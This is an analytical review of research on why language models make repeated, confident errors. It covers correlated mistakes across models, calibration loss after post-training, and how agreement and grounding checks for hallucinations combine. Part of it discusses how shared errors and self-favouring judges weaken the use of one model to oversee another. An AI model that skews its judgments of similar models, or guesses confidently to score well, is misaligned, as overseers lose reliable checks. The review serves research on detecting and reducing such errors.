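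Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite when they compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

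The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues exclude every case where the second model is right. Tan and colleagues include these cases and count an overlap only if the second model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

An invented example shows how far the measures can differ. Models A and B each answer 1,000 four-option questions and get 100 wrong. They are both wrong on 30 questions and choose the same wrong option on 15 of these. A repeats all its errors in every sample, and B repeats 12 of the 15 wrong answers it shares with A.

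| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions on which A and B give the same answer | 84.5% |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 50% |
| Correlation between being wrong | 0.22 |
| A's errors on which B gives the same wrong answer | 15% |
| A's repeated errors that B also repeats | 12% |

All five numbers describe the same pair of models. The fourth is the most useful for someone using B to check A, because it measures how many of A's errors B can't catch by disagreeing. B would disagree with 85 of A's 100 wrong answers and 70 of its 900 right ones.

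The strict requirement of repetition matters a lot in Darshan and colleagues' data. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, but Dream repeated an error on only 67 of those 248. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream named it once and gave two other wrong answers. Tan and colleagues' measure would not count this as an overlap, yet a user who asked Dream once might have received the same wrong answer.

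Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to deal with another problem. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from that alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is that chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the original pair and errors spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if observed and expected agreement are equal, and 1 only if the models are certain to pick the same option every time. If we treat each answer as certain, CAPA for A and B is (0.845 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.17. An older measure, error consistency,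 compares only which questions the models get wrong, so two models that missed the same questions but always picked different wrong options would count as perfectly alike.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy, so more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found this. On HELM, accuracy predicted shared errors better than having the same developer did.

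Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which limit how different two wrong answers can be. Exam writers also try to make wrong options tempting, so even unrelated models would probably choose the same wrong option more often than if they picked at random. Free-text answers can be wrong in many more ways, which may partly explain the low overlap Tan and colleagues found.

Shared mistakes also make a model less reliable as a judge of other models' answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, which inflated the scores of less accurate models because the judge accepted wrong answers that it shared. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without a key and found that each favoured models similar to itself, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of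 Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B was the less accurate of the two on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

### Frontier models as checkers

Ding compared GPT-4.1's majority answers on 46 GPQA questions with those of three Claude models. The last column is the rate expected if the errors of the two models being compared were unrelated, allowing for how often each model wrongly picks each answer letter.

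| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Rate | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus (p = 0.07). Agreement among the samples was high for both companies' models on these shared errors. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as it was on GPQA generally, then Opus gave the same wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions GPT-4.1 got wrong. All four models were wrong on six questions. The answer key may be wrong for some of these, in which case the models' agreement would suggest they were right.

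*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers is better, using the RewardBench benchmark. The errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The average correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. Switching from one provider's frontier model to another's therefore added little independence on this task.

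*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher correlations, of 0.74–0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but it uses a different measure. If an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1, even if they had nothing else in common.

A weaker model from another family may share fewer errors with the model it checks, but its own mistakes cause false alarms. Suppose model A, which makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, is checked by model C instead of B, and C gets 300 answers wrong, independently of A. C would disagree with about 90 of A's errors, compared with 85 for B, but also with about 270 of A's 900 right answers, compared with 70 for B.

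## Why do models become confident in wrong answers?

Researchers have proposed four main causes. Training text may repeat a common misconception. Training and grading may reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may concentrate probability on too few answers. In a long answer, an early mistake may lead to later ones. Of these causes, post-training has the strongest experimental support. The case for misconceptions rests mostly on examples, and the case for rewarded guessing rests mostly on a mathematical argument. False claims cluster in long answers, but the reason is less certain.

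### Misconceptions and strong associations

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If most of the text on a subject repeats one error, a model that predicts the text well will repeat it in nearly every sample. The aluminium answer is probably an example, as are the TruthfulQA errors that persisted when Ganesh and colleagues changed the prompt. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the original 2022 study of TruthfulQA.

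These examples fit the explanation but don't test it. Testing it would require training one model on text that contains the mistake and another on the same text with the mistake removed.

Many confident errors aren't popular beliefs. *The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint from September 2026, sorts the errors in a sample of 500 confident answers by type. About 44% are close neighbours of the right answer, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. Another 32% are more prominent than the right answer, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. A further 15% confuse contemporaries, and the rest are plausible names or numbers. Models could make most of these errors because the names often appear together in accurate text, but again the sorting doesn't test the cause.

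### Why accurate training text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that pre-training tends to produce errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can also serve as a classifier, by accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Suppose we test this classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. The model's own rate of false statements then has a lower limit:

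error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

Miscalibration is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability the training text gives them. It is usually small after pre-training. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier gets 20% of birthday statements wrong, the model should therefore state a false birthday at least about 40% of the time.

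*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier proved a special case for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model (one with only pre-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Neither proof explains why models become confident in wrong answers. In a well-calibrated model, only about one in twenty answers given with a probability of 0.95 is wrong. When such a model doesn't know a birthday, its samples vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did. Something else must make a model repeat the same wrong answer across samples.

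### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues think that grading partly explains why models become confident in wrong answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high benchmark scores may therefore be encouraging guesses.

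This scoring rule also favours giving the same guess every time. Suppose a model's probabilities for the egg question are 0.5 for one week, 0.3 for three weeks and 0.2 for five days, and each answer is right with that probability. Sampling in those proportions scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 on average, while always answering "one week" scores 0.5. Training for accuracy can therefore make a model give the same answer in every sample without adding any knowledge, and that answer would be wrong on half of such questions.

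Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would outweigh the existing incentive to guess. Their arithmetic is sound, but their examples don't show how much of any real model's confidence comes from grading. Measuring that would require training the same model under two scoring rules.

*The Alignment Paradox* gives indirect evidence from an experiment in which models were told to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. With Qwen3-8B, this removed 75% of the confident errors, but also 35% of the confident right answers. It removed only 8% of such errors with Mistral 7B and 5% with Llama 3.1 8B, barely more than the 4% and 3% that disappeared in a control run without the instruction. Permission to abstain was therefore not enough for two of the three models, but this doesn't refute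 Kalai and colleagues, since a prompt instruction can't undo an incentive that has already shaped the weights.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Kalai and Vempala noted in 2023 that post-training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* measures that loss of calibration by comparing five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had further training to follow requests. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets with greedy decoding. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

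The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, give the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Wrong share, base | Wrong share, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
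| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The increase is partly because the tuned models were more confident in general. Mistral 7B's confident right answers also rose, from 2,378 to 4,133. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose too. The base models' confident answers were about as reliable as their probabilities implied, whereas up to a quarter of the tuned models' confident answers were wrong.

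The researchers then followed one model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the public stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example replies, and DPO trains it on pairs of answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards answers that automatic checks find correct. First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens of an answer.

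| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

This comparison is stronger than the first because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and the answers stay about three tokens long. But the training data change at each stage, so we can't tell how much of each increase comes from the method rather than the data.

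A further experiment kept the data fixed. Starting from the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the researchers applied DPO repeatedly to the same 3,000 pairs of answers. DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × Δ)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and Δ is how far training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows. It is 0.31 when β × Δ is 1 and 0.007 when it is 5, so there is always some reward for widening the gap, though less and less. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. When the researchers put a ceiling on β × Δ, the count after eight passes was 1,559, or 35% lower.

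The experiment shows that prolonged preference training can increase confident errors. But the tuned Mistral model already made 1,615 such errors before the extra training, so prolonged training doesn't explain most of them. After a single pass, the ceiling reduced confident errors by only 2.4%.

### How much of the increase comes from the weights?

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers around the user's message. The researchers also gave three tuned models plain questions, without this format, to separate its effect from the effect of the weights.

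| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

*The Alignment Paradox* concludes that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. Its counts barely support that for Mistral and don't support it for Qwen or Llama. Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The base models' prompt also included two worked examples that the plain questions lacked, which may also have affected the comparison.

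The paper's figures are also sometimes inconsistent. Confident errors by Qwen3-8B rise 35-fold in the main comparison but tenfold in this one. Mistral's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after tuning in one table but rises on both datasets in another. Every version shows many more confident errors after tuning, so the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Does post-training make agreement useless?

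Most of the tuned models' confident errors recurred in ten new samples. For Mistral, the rate fell from 83% at a temperature of 0.5 to 68.4% at 0.7 and 44% at 1.0, the setting that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy. The right answer rarely replaced the wrong one, appearing in only about 7% of the new samples at 0.7.

The paper also reports that semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, but it doesn't specify which answers these figures cover. Its detailed tests of agreement on ordinary tuned models found AUROCs between about 0.51 and 0.55. Those tests cover only confident answers, and selecting confident answers lowers AUROC by itself.

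Suppose a model's samples disagree on 20 of 100 right answers and 70 of 100 wrong ones. A check that flags any disagreement has an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose also that the model is confident in 80 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, and that its samples disagree on 4 of those 80 and 3 of those 30. On the confident answers alone, the AUROC falls to 0.525, although the model and the check are the same.

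If 0.78 covers all the base models' answers and 0.51 covers only the tuned models' confident ones, much of the drop could come from the difference in which answers were counted. A general collapse after post-training is unlikely, because the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested had also been through post-training, and agreement over eight samples still reached average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79.

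The paper also reports two results for Qwen3-8B that can't both be right as printed. Agreement has an AUROC of 0.516, but a false positive rate of zero when it catches 95% of the errors, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95.

It is still plausible that agreement across samples works badly on confident answers. Post-training made confident errors more common, from at most 0.5% of the base models' answers to between 2.5% and 9.3% of the tuned models'. But the preprint doesn't establish that semantic entropy fails on tuned models in general. Its models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a commercial model without access to its base version.

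### Wrong answers despite the right knowledge

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact that it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, produced such errors in three steps:

1. They selected questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding and in repeated samples.
2. They asked each question again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
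3. They collected the new wrong answers and measured the model's certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy.

Each measure of certainty used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the Mistral models' wrong answers were classed as certain. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was at least as certain of its errors as the version with 9 billion.

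The confident errors also recurred on the same questions. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Llama 3.1 8B made a confident error under at least one introduction, 27% had a confident error under both when certainty was measured by first-token probability. Random selections of the model's errors overlapped by less than 4%. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3% for random selections.

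In the Alice and Bob version, the model might give wrong answers because they suit Bob's character. The introduction describes Alice as the smarter student and says that Bob only needs to pass and that guessing is better than not answering. The model then writes Bob's answers. But the errors also appeared with the child's request, which contains no such hint. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be confidently wrong even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly, but it doesn't explain why an irrelevant introduction changes the answer.

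Resampling with the same introduction would miss many of these errors. Asking the question without the introduction would expose them, because Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the models reliably answer correctly that way. Rewording methods such as SAC3 also rely on disagreement between answers to different versions of a question.

Simhi and colleagues also provide independent evidence that post-training makes models more confident in wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. They found a similar pattern in Llama and Gemma models. They also point out that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described poorer calibration after post-training, so the effect is probably not limited to small models.

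Token probabilities show how a model can store a right answer without producing it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the right answer's first token was among the five most likely in 46% of Mistral's confident errors on TriviaQA and 56% of Qwen's. In those cases, the wrong token was typically 90 to 200 times as likely as the right one, so a handful of samples would rarely include the right answer. On PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, the right token's median rank was 42nd for Mistral and 16th for Qwen, so many of those errors probably come from missing knowledge.

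### Mistakes that later sentences build on

Each prediction depends on the words already written, so one false statement can make others more likely. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024) describes models that give a wrong answer early and then support it with claims that they can identify as false when asked about them separately. The false factors that GPT-3.5 gave for 3691 fit this description.

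In a July 2026 preprint, Chakrabarti looked for the same pattern in longer answers. A Claude model with web search split Qwen3 models' answers into claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. To reduce the effect of difficult topics, Chakrabarti compared neighbouring claims only within answers that contained both kinds.

| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported one | Ratio |
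|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

These figures don't prove that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same topic. A model that lacks information about someone's education may get the university, the degree and the year wrong without any of these errors causing the others.

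Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable in the sense that their accuracy declines more within an answer. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to 28% at the end. It was still far more accurate throughout than the smallest model, whose rate started at 63%.

### What a model's own samples can't reveal

Chakrabarti's explanation depends on comparing the model, M, with a stronger model, O. For each token x that M might write next, their disagreement is

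δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

where p_M and p_O are the probabilities the two models give to x. The average of δ, weighted by M's probabilities, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. The average squared disagreement splits into two parts:

average of δ² = KL² + variance of δ

Suppose M gives "1932" and "1923" a probability of 0.5 each, while O gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The two values of δ are −0.59 and 1.61. KL is 0.51, so KL² is 0.26, and the variance is 1.21. If O had also given each year 0.5, both KL² and the variance would be zero. M's samples would be split evenly between the two years in both cases, so the variance can't be determined from them, however many there are.

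The same is true of KL, though, because it also depends on O's probabilities. The variance also describes fully repeated errors poorly. If M gives "1923" a probability of 1, δ has only one possible value, so the variance is zero and all the disagreement is in KL². The formula is correct, but it isn't enough on its own to determine how many errors an agreement check will miss.

To test whether the variance matters, Chakrabarti changed M's token probabilities during generation. Whenever M gave far too little probability to O's preferred token, the method reduced the variance of δ over the next few tokens and kept its average fixed. Across six models, this lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. Increasing the variance gave no clear benefit in the four models that allowed a proper comparison. The tests on those four used only about 20 answers each, and Chakrabarti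 picked the best settings after seeing the results. The method also needs O at every step, so it can help researchers study errors but isn't a practical way to fix them.

A second experiment changed only the tokens between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21–60% of the second claims. This is weaker evidence, because Chakrabarti selected only cases in which the second claim had been unsupported. In mixed answers, Qwen3-8B follows an unsupported claim with another only about half the time, so letting it write the second claim again without changing those tokens might have prevented as many. A more direct test would replace the first false claim with a true one and let the model continue.

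### Semantic entropy on later errors

Chakrabarti also calculated semantic entropy for unsupported claims from four Qwen3 models. It was 28–34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a run. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.255 on the first claims and 0.167 on those that followed. The comparison includes no supported claims and gives no AUROC. If semantic entropy also falls on true claims later in an answer, it could still separate true claims from false ones as well as it does earlier in the answer.

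The scoring method may have caused some of the drop. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other answers to the original prompt and sorted those answers into three groups: those that entailed the claim, those that contradicted it and those that did neither. If a model invents a detail that none of the 25 answers mentions, all 25 fall into the last group and the entropy is zero, the same as for a claim that all 25 support. Details that build on an earlier invention are especially likely to be missing from the other answers, so a low score may only mean that no other answer mentioned the subject. Asking the model direct questions about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues do for long answers, would avoid this problem.

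## How should the two signals be combined into a decision to flag an answer?

A system that calculates both scores can set a threshold for each, which gives four combinations. The table below applies when the model generated its samples with the retrieved passages in the prompt.

| Support | Agreement | Likeliest explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The passage is sound and the model followed it. Less often, the passage is false or concerns something else, and every sample repeats it. | Accept the answer for ordinary use. If a mistake would be costly, check the source's date and author or find an independent source. |
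| High | Low | The passages conflict or don't settle the question, or the question has several right answers. | Compare the competing answers and find the passage behind each. If the question is ambiguous, ask the user what they meant. |
| Low | High | The model learned the answer in pre-training and the search missed it, the checker failed to recognise a paraphrase, or the model is repeating an error. | Search again for the specific claim. If nothing turns up, ask a second model. |
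| Low | Low | The model is probably guessing. | Search again with different wording, and withhold the answer if that fails. |

The case in the second row often results from conflicting pages. If the search for the hard-boiled egg question returns both the food-safety page and the careless blog, six samples might give one week and four might give three weeks, with each answer supported by one of the pages.

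In the third row, both signals are the same for a right answer such as "Canberra" and a repeated error such as "aluminium", so the next step must use new evidence to tell them apart.

High scores on both checks (the first row) are stronger evidence that an answer is reliable when the documents come from a regularly updated company handbook than when they come from the open web.

### Why the signals are not independent

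Both scores can depend on the same passage. If the model draws ten samples with a passage in the prompt, the passage influences all ten. When the model repeats an error from the passage, the samples agree on the error and the grounding check finds support for it.

Suppose that a model is asked the egg question ten times without any passages, and answers "one week" six times, "three weeks" three times and "five days" once, for a semantic entropy of 0.90. The search then returns only the careless blog, and the model answers "three weeks" in all ten new samples. Semantic entropy falls to 0 and the grounding score is high, so the answer looks reliable by both signals even though it is now wrong in every sample.

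*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) reports a similar pattern in real tests. It compares uncertainty scores with and without retrieved passages. Uncertainty should rise when retrieval changes the answer for the worse, but in those cases average semantic entropy fell in all nine comparisons, by 10% to 36%, and most of the other scores fell too. A threshold chosen without passages would therefore let more of these errors through once the system uses retrieval. The averages don't show whether the scores still rank wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones, since uncertainty may fall even further when retrieval helps.

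A system can detect some of this dependence by drawing one set of samples with the passages and another without them:

- If both sets agree on the same answer, the passages and the weights both lead to it. This is better evidence than either set alone, though the page and the training data may contain the same misconception. The page may even have been part of the training data.
- If the samples vary without the passages but agree with them, the answer depends on the passages and is only as reliable as they are.
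- If each set agrees on a different answer, the passages have overridden what the model learned. They may be more recent, or they may be wrong, and settling the matter requires another source.
- If the samples vary in both sets, the passages haven't settled the question.

This doubles the number of samples, so a developer might reserve it for answers that pass both checks and where an error would be serious. Giving different samples different passages could also help, because one bad page would then affect only some of the samples.

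### How many errors pass both checks

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong, and each check catches 60% of the wrong ones. Each check misses 60. If the misses were independent, the number of wrong answers passing both would be

150 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 24

Now suppose that 40 of the 150 errors are repeated errors backed by a bad page. All 40 pass both checks. Each check still misses 60 errors in total, so it misses 20 of the other 110. If those misses are independent, about 4 of the 110 also pass both checks, for a total of about 44.

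Each check has the same catch rate in both cases, so a developer can't tell from separately published catch rates how well the checks work together. The developer has to run both on the same answers to find out.

The rule for combining the checks matters too. Suppose each check also flags 10% of the 850 correct answers, and these false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Accuracy of the answers kept |
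|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 85.0% |
| One check alone | 90 | 85 | 92.7% |
| Flag if either score is doubtful | 106 | 162 | 94.0% |
| Flag only if both scores are doubtful | 74 | 9 | 91.7% |

Flagging an answer when either check finds a problem catches 16 more errors than using one check alone, but nearly doubles the false alarms. If the two checks had missed errors independently, the same rule would have caught 126 errors, and 96.6% of the unflagged answers would have been right.

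### Tests on the same answers

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested both kinds of detector on the same 600 answers. Four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 150 questions, 50 each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. The sampling methods used five samples per question.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC on all 600 answers |
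|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model's confidence in its own claims | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | Overlap between the claims in different samples | 0.638 |
| Entailment | Support in the supplied text | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings across samples | 0.527 |
| Language-model judge | Support in the supplied text and general knowledge | 0.510 |
| Retrieval and entailment | Support in newly retrieved text | 0.454 |

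Agreement scores higher than grounding in this table, but the ranking is weak evidence because Cherif pooled answers from datasets with very different error rates: 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC. About three-quarters of the pairs behind each AUROC therefore compare a wrong answer from one of the first two datasets with a right answer from ARC. A detector can score well by giving ARC answers low doubt scores, even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a dataset. Pooling can also lower a detector's score. The last method in the table had an AUROC of about 0.6 on both TruthfulQA and Natural Questions but fell below chance on the pooled answers.

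An error rate of 2.5% on ARC is also implausibly low for models this small. The marking relied on automatic matching against the reference answers, which may have counted some wrong answers as correct.

Natural Questions gives the fairest comparison because it is the only one of the three datasets that comes with passages. Self-consistency reached 0.64 there, retrieval with entailment reached 0.61, and entailment against the supplied text reached 0.41. With only 200 answers, the gap between the first two is too small to show which is better.

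Cherif also reversed the scores of the last three methods in the table, because they tended to give right answers higher doubt scores than wrong ones. A developer needs labelled answers to do this. Cherif attributes the semantic entropy result to these small models converging on common misconceptions when they were wrong and varying more when they were right. That would be another case of repeated errors, but the unreversed AUROC of 0.473 is so close to 0.5 that the pattern could be chance.

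*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. None of the detectors compares an answer with retrieved text, so the study can't settle which kind of signal is better, but it does show how well agreement works when the prompt includes source text. On RAGTruth, across four Llama and Qwen models, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did about as well, at 0.62 to 0.74. Semantic entropy did worse, at 0.51 to 0.61, perhaps because RAGTruth's answers are long and two long answers rarely entail each other in full.

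Even these low figures may be too high. The main results contain more than 500 AUROCs, many of them just above 0.5 and none below it. Detectors that perform near chance should sometimes fall below 0.5, so the researchers may have reversed some scores after seeing the labels, as Cherif did.

### Does combining signals beat the better one alone?

Cherif did not merge the scores. The study instead proposes a router that predicts how risky an answer is and chooses one detector for it. The router would send 40% of answers to the entailment check, 25% to self-consistency and 35% to self-evaluation, which would cut the average number of extra model runs from five to three. Its estimated AUROC is 0.634, compared with 0.688 for self-evaluation alone. But that estimate is just the average of the three detectors' AUROCs, weighted by how often the router would use them:

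0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 = 0.634

A real router could do better or worse, because its AUROC would depend on which answers it sent to each detector and on how the three sets of scores compared.

Other studies have combined signals of a single kind, with mixed results. *BEACON* (2026) trains a classifier on 31 features, including semantic entropy, the similarity of the samples' embeddings and the stability of answers when the question is reworded. It reports an AUROC of 0.81, 0.23 higher than semantic entropy alone. With four features that need only five calls to the model, the classifier reached 0.78. However, the four single-dataset results the paper highlights are all lower, from 0.54 on BoolQ to 0.75 on TruthfulQA. The overall AUROC may therefore be higher because the classifier can tell apart datasets with different error rates, as in *HalluScan*.

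Gains elsewhere were small or absent:

- In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), adding a probe to semantic entropy for Llama 3.2 3B lowered the AUROC on all three datasets, for example from 0.884 to 0.863 on TriviaQA. The area under the precision-recall curve rose slightly on all three. All these changes were within the margin of error.
- Hussain and Kantarcioglu combined four detectors, one of them based on semantic entropy, and found no improvement over the best single detector on the collections where detection worked at all.
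- *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) combined several language-model judges. The results became more stable, but no combination beat the best judge on any measure, apparently because the judges made correlated errors.
- Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, added a measure of how closely a small model's tokens match a larger model's behaviour to ordinary confidence scores. This helped most in medicine and programming, with mixed results in mathematics.

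Combining several grounding measures can also make detection worse. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* links each sentence of an answer to every passage whose embedding is similar enough to the sentence's, then calculates five measures from the links. The simplest measure, the share of sentences with at least one link, had an AUROC of 0.589 on RAGTruth's questions, while a classifier using all five had an AUROC of 0.556.

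The study attributes this to opposite patterns in different models. Unsupported answers had slightly weaker links than supported ones for the Llama 2 models, but slightly stronger links for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. One unsupported GPT-4 answer, about cleaning a laptop keyboard, followed the passages' wording so closely that it got the highest possible score. The pattern for the GPT models is uncertain, since their error rates imply only about 6 unsupported answers from GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-3.5 in the test set.

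Reversing the score for GPT and Mistral answers raised the overall AUROC to 0.669. Most of the rise must come from comparing answers across the two groups, because the AUROC was only 0.524 within the Llama group and 0.509 within the GPT and Mistral group. Reversing one group's scores shifts them all relative to the other group's, which can raise the overall AUROC because the Llama models made more errors. The rise therefore doesn't show that the links are informative.

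None of these experiments tests the obvious combination, a grounding score added to an agreement score and compared with the better of the two. Fadeeva and colleagues come closer. Their detector starts from the fact that a claim can be true whether or not the passages support it:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

The paper uses AlignScore to estimate the probability that a claim is supported, and separate uncertainty scores to estimate the chance that it is true if supported and if unsupported. It reports that this detects false claims better than existing methods. In the formula, bad sources lower the chance that a supported claim is true. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being supported, and half of unsupported claims are true. If 95% of supported claims are true, the claim has about a 91% chance of being true. If the documents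 are poor and only 70% of supported claims are true, that chance falls to 68%, although the grounding score hasn't changed.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, M the cost of missing a wrong answer and F the cost of flagging a right one. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

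p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

In the invented example, flagging an answer when either score is doubtful catches about 33 more errors than requiring both to be doubtful, but it raises 153 more false alarms. Flagging on either score is the better rule if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. A medical service might choose it, while a trivia app might require both scores to be doubtful.

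The formula requires a probability, but most doubt scores aren't probabilities. In Cherif's data, answers with self-consistency doubt scores between 0.05 and 0.20 were wrong 39–69% of the time. Reading a score of 0.08 as an 8% risk would therefore mean accepting answers that were wrong at least a third of the time. Semantic entropy, after its reversal, matched error rates best but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, which shows that a score can be accurate on average and still be nearly useless for choosing which answers to flag.

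Further training can bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measure confidence by asking a model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For Qwen3-4B, the average gap between this confidence and accuracy fell from 0.163 to 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning. The training covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

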